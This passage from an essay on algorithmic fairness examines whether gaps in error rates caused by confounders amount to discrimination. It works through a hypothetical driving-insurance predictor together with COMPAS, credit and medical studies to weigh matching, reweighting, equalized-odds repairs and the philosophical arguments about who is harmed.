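Beigang's thesis *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023) develops the matching argument further and applies its criteria to a widely used tool for predicting reoffending. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a counterfactually fair predictor must violate ordinary equalized odds and ordinary predictive parity. The original driving predictor fits this pattern.

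Honenberger and colleagues used COMPAS data to test matching, with 8,732 records of Black and White defendants in Broward County. They counted a risk score of five or more as a flag. Within a type of charge, they sorted defendants into 18 categories by sex, age band and number of prior convictions (none, one or several). They then added or deleted randomly chosen records until both races had equal numbers in every category.

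| | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in outcome rates among flagged defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All charges, unmatched | 22.4 points | 5.1 points |
| Battery, unmatched | 16.1 | 8.2 |
| Battery, matched by adding records | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| Battery, matched by deleting records | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| Theft, unmatched | 16.4 | 3.5 |
| Theft, matched by adding records | 9.3 | 4.0 |

Matching removed about a third of the gap in false positive rates for battery and more than 40% of the gap for theft. Black defendants had the higher false positive rate in every dataset. The disagreement between equalized odds and predictive parity also shrank, though mostly because the error-rate gaps were smaller.

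Honenberger and colleagues think the gap that remains after matching strengthens the case that COMPAS is unfair by the standard of equalized odds. But the matching was coarse, so it seems premature to me to draw conclusions from that gap about how COMPAS treats similar defendants.

A defendant with two prior convictions and one with twenty fall into the same category, so the matched groups may still differ in their risk of reoffending. Honenberger and colleagues mention socioeconomic status as a possible hidden cause.

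Matching can also hide the effect of police profiling on the gap, if profiling gives Black defendants more prior convictions and the matching is on convictions. Adding and deleting records can also distort the data. When Honenberger and colleagues drew random matched pairs from all charges, the gap fell to 8.4 points, but 51% of the defendants in those pairs had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data. They advise against using the matched dataset.

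### Reweighting and the choice of variable

Pfohl and colleagues keep everyone in the data and change how much each person counts. To compare disabled drivers with the whole population at the same mix of abilities, they would weight each driver by the probability that a driver of that ability is disabled. This probability is 30% for poor drivers and 5% for good ones, so the 200 poor drivers count as 60 and the 800 good drivers as 40. If the disabled group's error rates still differ from the weighted population's, ability does not fully explain the gap.

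Pfohl and colleagues also describe a version that reweights one group to resemble another. Each poor non-disabled driver counts as 60/140 of a person and each good one as 40/760, so a poor driver counts about eight times as much. They prefer the comparison with the whole population because the weights in this version can become extreme. If only three of the non-disabled drivers were poor drivers, each would count as twenty people.

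The second version is easier to follow in the driving table, and it shows how much depends on the variable:

| Non-disabled drivers, reweighted to the disabled group's mix of | False positive rate | True positive rate | Accidents among flagged drivers | Accidents overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16.6% | 35.5% | 26.9% | 14.7% |
| accidents | 16.6% | 35.5% | 45.4% | 28.0% |
| records | 41.4% | 66.1% | 26.9% | 18.7% |
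| ability | 40.0% | 61.4% | 37.4% | 28.0% |
| **Disabled drivers, for comparison** | **40.0%** | **61.4%** | **37.4%** | **28.0%** |

Reweighting by accidents cannot change the error rates, because each rate is calculated only among drivers with the same outcome. Equalizing the outcome rates this way does remove the contradiction between the two complaints. After reweighting, flagged non-disabled drivers crash more often than flagged disabled drivers, so both comparisons make the predictor look harsh on disabled people. But equal outcome rates still don't show how the predictor treats drivers of equal ability.

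Reweighting by records removes nearly all of the gap, leaving a small one in the opposite direction. But we can learn little about the predictor from this, as from any comparison of people with the same inputs. Reweighting doesn't change the accident rate among flagged drivers, because they all have blemished records.

Only reweighting by ability closes the gap in every column. It would also do so if impaired sight caused poor driving, so reweighting cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator.

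### When an optimal model fails equalized odds

Pfohl and colleagues also ask when we should expect a gap even from the best possible model, one that reports the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. They consider several ways in which groups can differ:

| How the groups differ | Does the diagram guarantee equalized odds for the best model without group membership? | What accounts for differences in that model's performance? |
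|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different features, which lead to the outcome in the same way | No | The features, or the model's score |
| Outcome shift: the same features, which lead to the outcome in different ways | No | None of features, outcome or score |
| Label shift: different rates of an outcome that produces the features in the same way | Yes | The outcome |
| Presentation shift: the same rate of an outcome that produces the features in different ways | No | None of features, outcome or score |

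Label shift would occur if a disease were more common in one group but caused the same symptoms in both. Only label shift guarantees equalized odds, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. Combinations of these differences don't guarantee it.

For the best model that uses group membership, the score accounts for the differences in performance in every row, so any gap in its error rates is a case of infra-marginality.

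A model that measured driving ability would be a case of covariate shift, so it should fail equalized odds, and it does. A model that uses the driving record doesn't fit any of the rows exactly, because the record neither causes accidents nor results from them. But disabled drivers have more accidents than others with the same record. In such cases neither the features nor the outcome accounts for the gap, which is consistent with the reweighted table.

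Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data, training models on 50,000 people and testing them on 20,000 for each kind of difference, and the results generally matched. For models that didn't use group membership, reweighting by features removed the differences in prediction error only under covariate shift or when the groups' features barely overlapped. Reweighting by the outcome removed them only under label shift.

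They then used Californian census data to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000 a year and whether someone on a low income had public health insurance, and compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. For income, the features accounted for much of the difference in performance, and adding race improved the predictions only slightly. For insurance, the features generally did not account for the differences, and adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group. Something outside the recorded features therefore seems to connect race with insurance, but the test does not identify it, and nobody knows the true causal diagram for these data.

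Pfohl and colleagues warn that under covariate shift, reweighting closes the gap even for a badly fitted model, if the model ignores group membership. In the driving example, a predictor that flagged drivers with *clean* records would show no gap after reweighting by ability, because records are unrelated to disability among drivers of equal ability.

### When nobody has measured ability

An insurer probably doesn't know its customers' driving ability, but it might have a rough measure of it. Suppose it gives everyone a driving test that 80% of good drivers pass and 80% of poor drivers fail. Reweighting the non-disabled drivers to match the disabled group's mix of test results raises their false positive rate from 16.6% to only 21.2%, which leaves 18.8 points of the 23.4-point gap. If the test were right for 95% of good drivers and 95% of poor drivers, 8.1 points would remain. In both cases,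 ability explains the whole gap, and the remainder is due only to the test's errors. Measurement error could also explain the gap that remained after matching in the COMPAS data.

Without even a rough measure, the auditor can still ask what a hidden trait would have to be like to explain the gap. If the trait is the only thing connecting disability with flags among accident-free drivers, then

$$\text{gap}=\left(\text{effect of the trait on the flag rate}\right)\times\left(\text{difference in how common the trait is}\right).$$

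Poor ability raises the flag rate by 60 points and is 39 points more common among accident-free disabled drivers than among other accident-free drivers. Multiplying the two gives the 23.4-point gap. A trait that raised the flag rate by 30 points would have to be 78 points more common to produce the same gap, and one that raised it by less than 23.4 points could not explain the whole gap, however common it was. This simple form of sensitivity analysis can rule out weak confounders as the full explanation but cannot show that a strong one exists.

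Another option is to report a range, as the *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* does for the direct, indirect and spurious effects on a prediction. A hidden variable with a limited number of values can reproduce both the data and the effect of interest, however complicated the hidden causes are. With four yes/no variables, 17 values are enough. The method repeatedly draws hidden distributions that fit the data, calculates the effect for each, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 people, the ranges contained the true values.

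Applied to COMPAS, the method gave these contributions to the difference in the chance of a score above five:

| | Observed difference | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants compared with all others | 25.4 points | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 compared with under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men compared with women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

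These are differences in scores among all defendants, not in error rates. The range for race is narrow because the diagram has no causal path from race to the score, so the spurious paths account for the whole difference. The diagram combines the researchers' assumptions with the output of an algorithm that searches the data for possible causal structures.

The paper's introductory example includes an arrow from race to criminal record, because judges may be stricter with some defendants. Adding that arrow to the COMPAS diagram would create an indirect path, which could account for some of the 25 points. The ranges for age and sex are too wide to determine even the direction of the spurious effect. Even a wholly spurious effect might be harmful, since the paper argues that a score may still disadvantage Black defendants by inferring something like their postcode.

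Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) use a more elaborate sensitivity analysis in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*. They want lenders and other institutions to publish a causal diagram in advance and mark which paths from the protected attribute are acceptable. Their "causal harm rate" is the share of people whose prediction would change if the attribute changed along only the unacceptable paths. To test it, they add a hidden yes/no confounder to the model, increase its strength in steps, and recalculate the rate each time.

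In simulated loan applications with direct discrimination by gender, the harm rate was 43%. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval was still about 21% with the strongest confounder tested. Leaving the arrow from gender to the outcome out of the causal diagram had a much larger effect, lowering the estimated rate to 1.2%, and the audit missed the discrimination completely. The analysis varies the strength of one hidden confounder but assumes the rest of the diagram is correct.

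Kareem and Çeliktaş also analysed 1,000 applicants in the German Credit dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and a direct effect of sex in the assumed diagram. The equalized odds gap was 7.2 points, but the causal harm rate was 20.4%, and its lower bound did not fall below 17.2% at any strength of confounding. They conclude that observational measures understate the harm when other features partly mask a forbidden effect.

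Such masking can happen, as the simulation with the growing direct effect showed, but the two German figures are not on the same scale. The harm rate counts every changed prediction, in either direction, while an error-rate gap is a net difference between groups. If changing the sex of 100 applicants turned 12 approvals into refusals and 8 refusals into approvals, the harm rate would be 20%, but the approval rate would fall by only 4 points.

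## Who is harmed when equalized odds is enforced

It is tempting to conclude from the driving example that equalized odds penalises disabled people. That conclusion can mean three things:

- The predictor burdens disabled drivers. This is true, since it flags 46% of them and 19.3% of the others, but it would be just as true if nobody had ever thought of equalized odds.
- Equalized odds condemns a predictor that may be innocent. This is the complaint that Ritov and colleagues make. If they are right, the test wrongs the insurer, but a failed test takes nothing away from a disabled driver.
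- Changing the predictor until it passes makes disabled drivers worse off.

Only the last of these is about harm done by equalized odds. The other two, if anything, suggest the opposite. If a predictor puts disabled drivers at a disadvantage, we would expect a rule against that to help them. To find out whether it does, we have to enforce the rule and see who gets flagged.

### Repairing the driving predictor

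Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to enforce equalized odds called post-processing, which changes some of a finished predictor's outputs without retraining it. The changes depend only on the original output, the person's group and chance. For a yes/no predictor and two groups, there are four numbers to choose: the probability of flagging a disabled driver with a blemished record, the probability of flagging one with a clean record, and the same two probabilities for other drivers.

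Clearing some flagged drivers at random lowers the false positive rate and the true positive rate in the same proportion. Flagging some unflagged drivers at random moves both rates the same fraction of the way towards 100%. The pairs of rates that a group can reach form a parallelogram, whose corners correspond to flagging nobody, flagging everybody, the original predictor and its exact opposite. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so that pair must lie where the two parallelograms overlap. We find the pair with the lowest expected loss in the overlap by solving a small linear program.

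Suppose again that a missed accident is five times as bad as a needless flag. The cheapest solution keeps a share $k$ of the flags on disabled drivers and adds flags to a share $r$ of the unflagged others, where

$$0.400\,k = 0.166 + 0.834\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.614\,k = 0.355 + 0.645\,r.$$

The first equation matches the false positive rates, and the second matches the true positive rates. Solving them gives $k\approx 0.743$ and $r\approx 0.158$. The insurer therefore randomly clears about a quarter of the flagged disabled drivers and randomly flags about 16% of the other drivers with clean records.

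| Share flagged | Disabled, before | Disabled, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers without an accident | 40.0% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 29.7% |
| Drivers with an accident | 61.4% | 45.6% | 35.5% | 45.6% |
| Good drivers | 10% | 7.4% | 10% | 24.2% |
| Poor drivers | 70% | 52.0% | 70% | 74.7% |

If a flag means a higher premium, enforcing equalized odds helps disabled drivers, whether they drive well or badly, and harms the other drivers. It especially harms the good ones, who become more than three times as likely as good disabled drivers to get a flag. Unlike the original predictor, the repaired one treats drivers of equal ability differently. About 12 disabled drivers with a 37% risk of an accident lose their flags, while 114 other drivers with a 12% risk get one.

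Enforcing equalized odds also harms the insurer. It misses 87 accidents instead of 96, but needless flags rise from 156 to about 250, so the weighted total of errors, using the insurer's own weights, rises by nearly 8%.

Under equalized odds, this solution is best only if a missed accident counts for between about 3.4 and 6.8 needless flags. Below that range, the insurer does best to flag nobody, and above it, to flag everybody. At a weight of three, an unconstrained insurer would still do better to flag everyone with a blemished record, but an insurer bound by equalized odds would gain nothing from using the record.

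### When a flag brings help

Now suppose the insurer offers flagged drivers free lessons, and the table shows the accidents that would happen without those lessons. The table and the repair are the same, but the repair now harms the disabled drivers. Among disabled drivers who would have an accident without lessons, the share offered lessons falls from 61% to 46% after the repair. Among other drivers who would have an accident without lessons, it rises from 35% to 46%.

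Enforcing equalized odds helps disabled drivers when a flag is a burden and hurts them when it is a benefit. Confounding gave them more flags than other drivers with the same outcome, and enforcing equalized odds removes the extra flags.

If the number of lessons is fixed, enforcing equalized odds leaves both groups worse off. The repair above requires about 323 lessons instead of 220. With only 220, the best solution that satisfies equalized odds exactly reaches 31% of the drivers in need in each group. That is half the previous figure for disabled drivers, and it is also lower than the previous 35% for other drivers. About half the flagged disabled drivers and a third of the flagged others lose their lessons to randomly chosen people with clean records.

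The diabetes example from Corbett-Davies and Goel is a realistic case in which being flagged helps the patient. Doctors who apply the same 1.5% risk cut-off to everyone screen a larger share of Asian Americans than of White Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, they would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Asian Americans with a 2% risk would then miss a test worth having, and White Americans with a 1.2% risk would get a test not worth having. These cut-offs equalize screening rates rather than error rates, but equalizing false positive rates would have a similar effect because about nine in ten people in each group don't have diabetes.

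Nobody gains in this example, because one person's blood test doesn't help anyone else. In insurance, by contrast, lowering one driver's premium may raise another's. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument that equal error rates harm people "without any clear compensating benefits" is strongest in medicine, where patients don't compete and each benefits from a correct decision.

### What the repair costs in accuracy

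Ritov and colleagues tried randomization on a simulated selection test. Each candidate has an unobserved ability, which is higher on average in one group. The test score measures ability with noise and also favours the stronger group. They used a linear program to find the smallest random changes to the scores that achieve equalized odds. The program generally has to randomize both groups' scores, as the driving repair did.

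They measured accuracy by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better:

| | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction from the full score | 0.1898 | 0.1820 |
| Best prediction using only two categories | 0.2064 | 0.1990 |
| Two categories with equalized odds | 0.2092 | 0.2001 |

The error rises by about 10% in each group, mostly from reducing a detailed score to two categories. Equalized odds accounts for only 14% of the increase in the weaker group and 6% in the stronger one, so it would add little error for an institution that was going to make a yes/no decision anyway.

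This result favors equalized odds, but it doesn't apply to the driving example. In the simulation, a candidate from the weaker group scores lower on average than an equally able candidate from the stronger group, and the repair can remove that bias. The driving record has no such bias. An average error also doesn't show which candidates lost a place.

The loss was larger in Hardt and colleagues' own study, which used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender who profits from a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them keep up their payments, and calculated the best lending rule under several constraints:

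| Constraint | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black applicants who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than White or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removes that gap. Equalized odds also requires equal treatment of people who will default, so the lender can't predict better for any group than for the group whose scores are least informative. Hardt and colleagues report that this makes lending more cautious, so reliable borrowers of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan. They seem to be comparing equalized odds with equal opportunity, not with the single cut-off, so the result suggests that Black borrowers would do better under equal opportunity but doesn't show that they would have done better with no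 constraint.

### Detention before trial

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) give the best-known estimate of the harm from equalizing error rates. Using the Broward County data on 3,377 Black and White defendants, they trained a model to predict, without using race, whether each would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants.

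Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone above a single risk cut-off. Among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants. If these two rates must be equal, the best rule uses a separate cut-off for each race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that switching to separate cut-offs would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7%, and that 14% of those detained would have been released under the single cut-off. They constrained only false positive rates. Full equalized odds also constrains true positive rates, so it would increase violent crime by at least as much, and probably by more.

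Closing the gap means lowering the cut-off for White defendants and raising it for Black defendants, so the low-risk detainees must be White. Black defendants gain, at least as defendants. Low-risk White defendants and the victims of the additional crimes lose.

In the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that enforcing equalized odds harms Black communities as well. Suppose that detention is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equalizing false positive rates would require a detention threshold of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints the two figures the other way round, which contradicts its own conclusion that White defendants face too strict a standard.) Most violent crime happens between people who know each other and are usually of the same race. If Black defendants with a risk of 25% to 31% go free, most victims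 of those who reoffend will therefore be Black.

The strength of this argument depends on the 25% cut-off, which implies that detaining four people is justified if it prevents one violent crime, whoever the four people are. Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that detaining a Black defendant might do more damage to society than detaining a White one, in which case different cut-offs could be justified. A Black community that took that view might well prefer the higher cut-off. But it would be choosing that cut-off on its merits, and its choice would equalize the false positive rates only by coincidence.

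### When the repair can't use group membership

Post-processing requires data on who is disabled, so an insurer that is not allowed to use disability when it sets premiums needs another method. A common one is to use the protected attribute while training the model and withhold it afterwards. The model then has to infer group membership from its other inputs.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows how equalizing hiring rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. The paper simulates 2,000 job applicants whose past employer hired purely on experience. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, so the employer hired far more men. The women also had longer hair. When Lipton and colleagues trained a model to hire men and women at nearly equal rates without seeing their sex, it scored long-haired applicants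 higher. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience were hired.

They found the same thing in real applications to a master's programme at an American university. The original decisions showed almost no difference between the sexes, so they created one by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections in the data. They then trained a model on the altered data with the same kind of constraint. Among the test applicants, the constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of 5 women. These women resembled the typical male applicant in other respects, such as their country or field of interest.

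Both experiments enforce equal acceptance rates, not equalized odds, and Lipton and colleagues say that their results don't directly cover criteria such as equal opportunity. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the criterion. If an insurer had to close the error-rate gap without seeing who was disabled, it might favour drivers of adapted cars, and a disabled driver with an ordinary car would pay more as a result. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) uses the hair example to argue more broadly that methods that close a gap without accounting for its cause can make the underlying injustice worse.

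Lipton and colleagues propose using the protected attribute openly and giving each group its own cut-off. The best candidates in each group are then selected first, and an employer can add the condition that no woman loses a place because of the adjustment. This kind of harm therefore comes from hiding the attribute from the model rather than from wanting equal rates.

### Levelling down

Philosophers have long objected to strict equality because it can be achieved by making the better-off worse off and helping nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods routinely do this. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. A hospital can first lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.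 Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the hospital can close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers among White patients, which does nothing for Black patients.

Software that enforces a fairness criterion such as equal true positive rates lowers the better-off group's rate as well as raising the worse-off group's. The criterion doesn't specify the common rate, so the software uses whichever rate reduces accuracy least. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain some. Changing a few in each group therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group's rate all the way to the better-off group's.

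Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits to see how each group's rates changed. In census data on income, equalizing true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Equalizing true negative rates (the share of people without the outcome whom the predictor doesn't flag) lowered the rate for women and raised it for men. In German credit data, women gained and men lost. These are only two standard datasets, but they show that the protected group often gains, as the disabled drivers did when a flag raised their premiums. Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods narrowed the gap by lowering every group's true positive rate. Many researchers report only the size of the gap, which doesn't show whose rates rose or fell.

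When Mittelstadt and colleagues say that the disadvantaged group normally gains, they mean the group with the lower rate. The group people worry about usually has the lower rate, but confounding can give it the higher one. In the free lessons example, disabled drivers have the higher true positive rate because more of them are poor drivers. They are therefore the advantaged group by this measure, and they are levelled down.

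Mittelstadt and colleagues instead recommend leveling up, which means setting a minimum rate that every group must reach. The insurer could keep the disabled drivers' lessons as they are and offer more to everybody else. To reach 61% of the other drivers in need, it would have to give lessons to about 292 more people chosen at random from those with clean records, of whom about 34 would otherwise have had an accident. Nobody loses a lesson, but this is an expensive way to reach 34 people. It also fails equalized odds, because the false positive rate rises to 50% for the other drivers and stays at 40% for disabled drivers.

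More recent work mostly takes the risk of levelling down for granted and looks for ways to prevent it:

- *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes requiring equal benefits only on condition that no group ends up worse off than it would have been without the requirement.
- *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) applies a similar condition to the error of image and language models, which must not rise for any group.
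- *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) proves that putting more weight on equality between groups can lower the acceptance rate of the advantaged group. Putting more weight on the position of the worst-off group never lowers anyone's.

*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) designs environmental policies under a limited budget and finds that the fair policy reduces the benefit to areas with little poverty. Guaranteeing those areas what they would have received from the most beneficial policy at a 20% budget requires a budget of at least 30%. It also leaves a larger gap between rich and poor areas than the fair policy without the guarantee.

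As part of a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as jobs, so that their audience better matches the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the change with real advertisements. The mismatch shrank, but the advertisements became more expensive, so fewer people saw them. The settlement's targets did not prevent Meta from meeting them in this way.

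A simulation in *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) had a more favourable result. With no constraint, the platform showed useful advertisements to the disadvantaged group less often, by more than 10% in some scenarios. Any of three standard fairness constraints brought the difference close to zero. Both of these studies concern who sees an advertisement, and neither tests equalized odds. They suggest that the disadvantaged group can gain a larger share while the total shrinks, so whether its members are better off depends on which effect is larger.

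### Would better data avoid the harm?

Hardt and colleagues say a company should turn to post-processing, and the randomization it can involve, only when it can no longer invest in better features and more data. They see equalized odds partly as an incentive to make those investments. If a lender predicts badly for a small group, an ordinary profit-maximizing rule lets the harm fall on the group's reliable borrowers. Under equalized odds the lender loses profit instead, and it can reduce that loss by improving its predictions.

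Collecting more data is a good way to reduce a gap in error rates when the gap comes from poor information about one group. If a cancer model misses more cases among Black patients because it learned mainly from White patients, training it on more data from Black patients will help it find more cancers without harming anyone.

That reply is weak in the Broward County data, where the gap in false positive rates exists even though the model ranks defendants by risk about equally well within each racial group. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the model worse by giving low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score, until the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to match the rate for White defendants. Given one Black defendant who reoffended violently and one who didn't, the altered model scored the reoffender as higher risk only 57% of the time, down from 76%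 and barely better than chance. A county could therefore equalize false positive rates, which is half of equalized odds, by discarding information about Black defendants, and which of them it detained would then depend largely on chance.

Confounding makes the problem worse. In the driving example, the obvious improvement is to measure ability itself, but that would widen both gaps. Suppose the insurer measured ability perfectly and flagged exactly the 200 poor drivers. To satisfy equalized odds at the same five-to-one weighting, it would have to clear about a third of the disabled drivers it knew to be poor and flag a quarter of the non-disabled drivers it knew to be good.

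Hardt and colleagues are still right that the insurer has a reason to improve its data, because even after this repair its total cost is about 9% lower than with the repaired driving record. But the repair itself costs about twice as much. Only data about the accidents themselves, such as who will meet a patch of ice on a bend, would close the gap, and no insurer can collect those in advance.

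## Is a gap caused by a confounder discrimination?

Closing an error-rate gap always leaves somebody worse off, so it matters whether the gap was a wrong in the first place. Ritov and colleagues think that a gap like the one in the driving example isn't. The simplest argument for their view, the causal argument, has two premises. The first is that discriminating against people because of a characteristic requires the characteristic to affect how somebody treats them. The second is that disability doesn't affect who gets a flag in the original driving story. So the 40% false positive rate among disabled drivers, however unwelcome, is not discrimination against disabled people.

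### No effect, no discrimination

Traag and Waltman build the first premise into their definitions. A *bias* is a direct causal effect that we consider unjustified. A *disparity* is a causal effect, direct or indirect, that includes a bias along its path. In one of their examples, an employer demands a high-school diploma that its jobs don't require, and race affects who has a diploma. The employer has a diploma bias but no racial bias, and the diploma bias produces a racial disparity in hiring. If an attribute has no causal effect on a decision, there can be a difference between groups but no bias or disparity. The gap between the drivers is such a difference.

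Traag and Waltman's own example of a fair predictor that fails equalized odds is a model that predicts religiosity from church attendance. Race and religiosity both affect how often people go to church, so the model gives different predictions, on average, to equally religious people of different races. Traag and Waltman call it fair because they consider none of the causal links unjustified. This is not a case of confounding, since race affects the prediction through attendance. Calling the model fair depends on judging that effect acceptable, and Traag and Waltman say that data cannot settle such judgements. Someone whom the model classifies as irreligious because their community prays at home might well disagree that the effect is acceptable.

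Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches a similar conclusion by describing a predictor that hardly anyone could call unfair. Everybody receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

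| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |

Hedden checks eleven statistical criteria, and the predictor fails all of them except calibration within groups. Hedden uses "unfair" to mean unfair to people in virtue of their group, meaning that group membership causes or explains how the algorithm treats them. So Hedden also relies on the first premise of the causal argument.

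This example has no confounder, because the coins differ between the rooms only by chance. There would be one if the organisers sent most of the people with very high or very low labels to room A. The coin would then affect both the room and the prediction, just as driving ability affects both disability and the driving record. The predictor would still use only the label, and it is hard to see how the new seating plan could make it unfair.

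A more important difference is that a coin's label gives the exact chance for that coin, whereas a blemished driving record can belong to a good or a poor driver. Scores based on the record therefore fail calibration within groups, the one criterion that Hedden's example does not rule out. Hedden suggests that failing calibration amounts to treating people differently because of their group, but that seems wrong for the driving predictor, which ignores disability. If calibration and blindness to group membership conflict, Hedden is inclined to give up blindness. This would harm good disabled drivers, since the insurer with a one-in-six cut-off flagged every one of them once it used disability. Hedden can therefore use the coins to answer the complaint about error rates, but someone who accepts the rest of Hedden's view could still object to the driving predictor.

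### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the example but deny that it shows much about real predictions. We can find out a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers have to follow a thousand other 50-year-olds and count the deaths, because nobody can live through the same decade repeatedly. Hedden's predictor uses data about the person's own coin, while almost all machine learning uses data about other people.

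Viganò and colleagues think this matters morally. They argue that people have a right to be treated as individuals, and that judging them by what others did goes against this right. Other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the prediction prevents a greater harm. Even then, there may be conditions on who suffers from the errors, and equalized odds may be one of them, though they don't show that it is. Hertweck (2023), summarising the paper under the same title, writes that the question "remains undetermined" for most machine learning.

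The driving predictor relies on statistics about other people. It uses the driver's own record, but the insurer knows that a blemish means a 29% risk only from data on other drivers' accidents.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, replies by changing the example. Suppose a factory makes coins in runs, all the coins in a run have the same bias, and the labels come from past tosses of other coins in the run. Society uses the predictions to hand out scarce goods that it has decided to distribute by lottery. The predictions are now based on other people's coins and have real consequences, but nothing seems unfair, even though the error rates still differ between the rooms.

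This example doesn't quite match the driving case either, because the coins in a run are identical and the drivers with blemished records are not. A closer analogy would mix 10% coins with 40% coins in every run and label them all with the average. People with 10% coins could then complain that other people's coins had inflated their labels, but this would be true in both rooms. Similarly, a good driver with a blemished record can object to paying for the poor drivers who have one, and 10% of good drivers are in this position whether or not they are disabled. The right to be treated as an individual therefore gives these good drivers a complaint against the insurer, but it doesn't give disabled people a special one. To show that disabled people have a special complaint, we need an argument about how the errors are distributed between the two groups.

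### The claim of a driver who won't crash

One argument that the gap is discrimination can be called the argument from claims. The insurer justifies its surcharge by the accidents it expects, so a driver who won't have an accident has a claim not to pay it. The insurer fails to respect this claim for 40% of the disabled drivers who have it, compared with 16.6% of the non-disabled drivers who do. The cause of the difference doesn't cancel anyone's claim, because a disabled driver who won't have an accident still won't have one, whatever produced the pattern in the records. On this view, exposing one group to more undeserved burdens can be discrimination, even if group membership doesn't explain any single burden.

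Fleisher similarly argues that a gap in false positive rates is especially troubling in pretrial detention because it shows who is harmed more by needless imprisonment.

Hardt and colleagues give another reason to transfer "the burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker, which is that the insurer can reduce its uncertainty and a driver can't. They also point out that an uncertain score can be more closely related to the protected attribute than the outcome is. In the driving example, disabled drivers are 13.3 percentage points more likely than others to have an accident but 26.7 points more likely to be flagged, which is twice the real difference.

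But enforcing equalized odds transfers only part of the burden to the insurer. The repaired predictor also flagged 114 non-disabled drivers with clean records. An insurer that wanted to bear the cost of its uncertainty could instead refund the surcharge to everyone who finished the year without an accident. This would fully respect the claim in both groups and require no data on disability, but it would be expensive because 156 of the 220 flagged drivers would get their money back.

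The weak point of the argument is the phrase "won't have an accident". When the insurer sets the premium, nobody knows who won't have one, including the drivers themselves, and future good luck seems a weak basis for a claim today. If the claim belongs instead to people who drive well, the insurer violates it at the same rate in both groups. Of the 28.8 disabled drivers who are needlessly flagged, 25.2 are poor drivers, so most of the people behind the 40% figure would have no such claim.

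The strength of this reply depends on what the insurer or court is predicting. Missing a patch of ice is largely luck, whereas not committing a crime usually reflects a defendant's choices. It would be insulting to describe a defendant who stays out of trouble as a high-risk person who got lucky. Hedden also grants that human behaviour isn't chancy in the way that coin tosses are, though the coin argument isn't meant to depend on chanciness. The argument from claims therefore seems much stronger for detention than for car insurance.

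### Changing where the confounder comes from

Both arguments leave out the reason some people drive badly. We can test them by varying that reason while keeping the numbers in the driving table the same.

**Carelessness.** Suppose the 200 poor drivers speed and look at their phones. They could have driven better, and the gap does not seem unjust to disabled people. The causal argument gives the right answer, and the argument from claims looks too strict.

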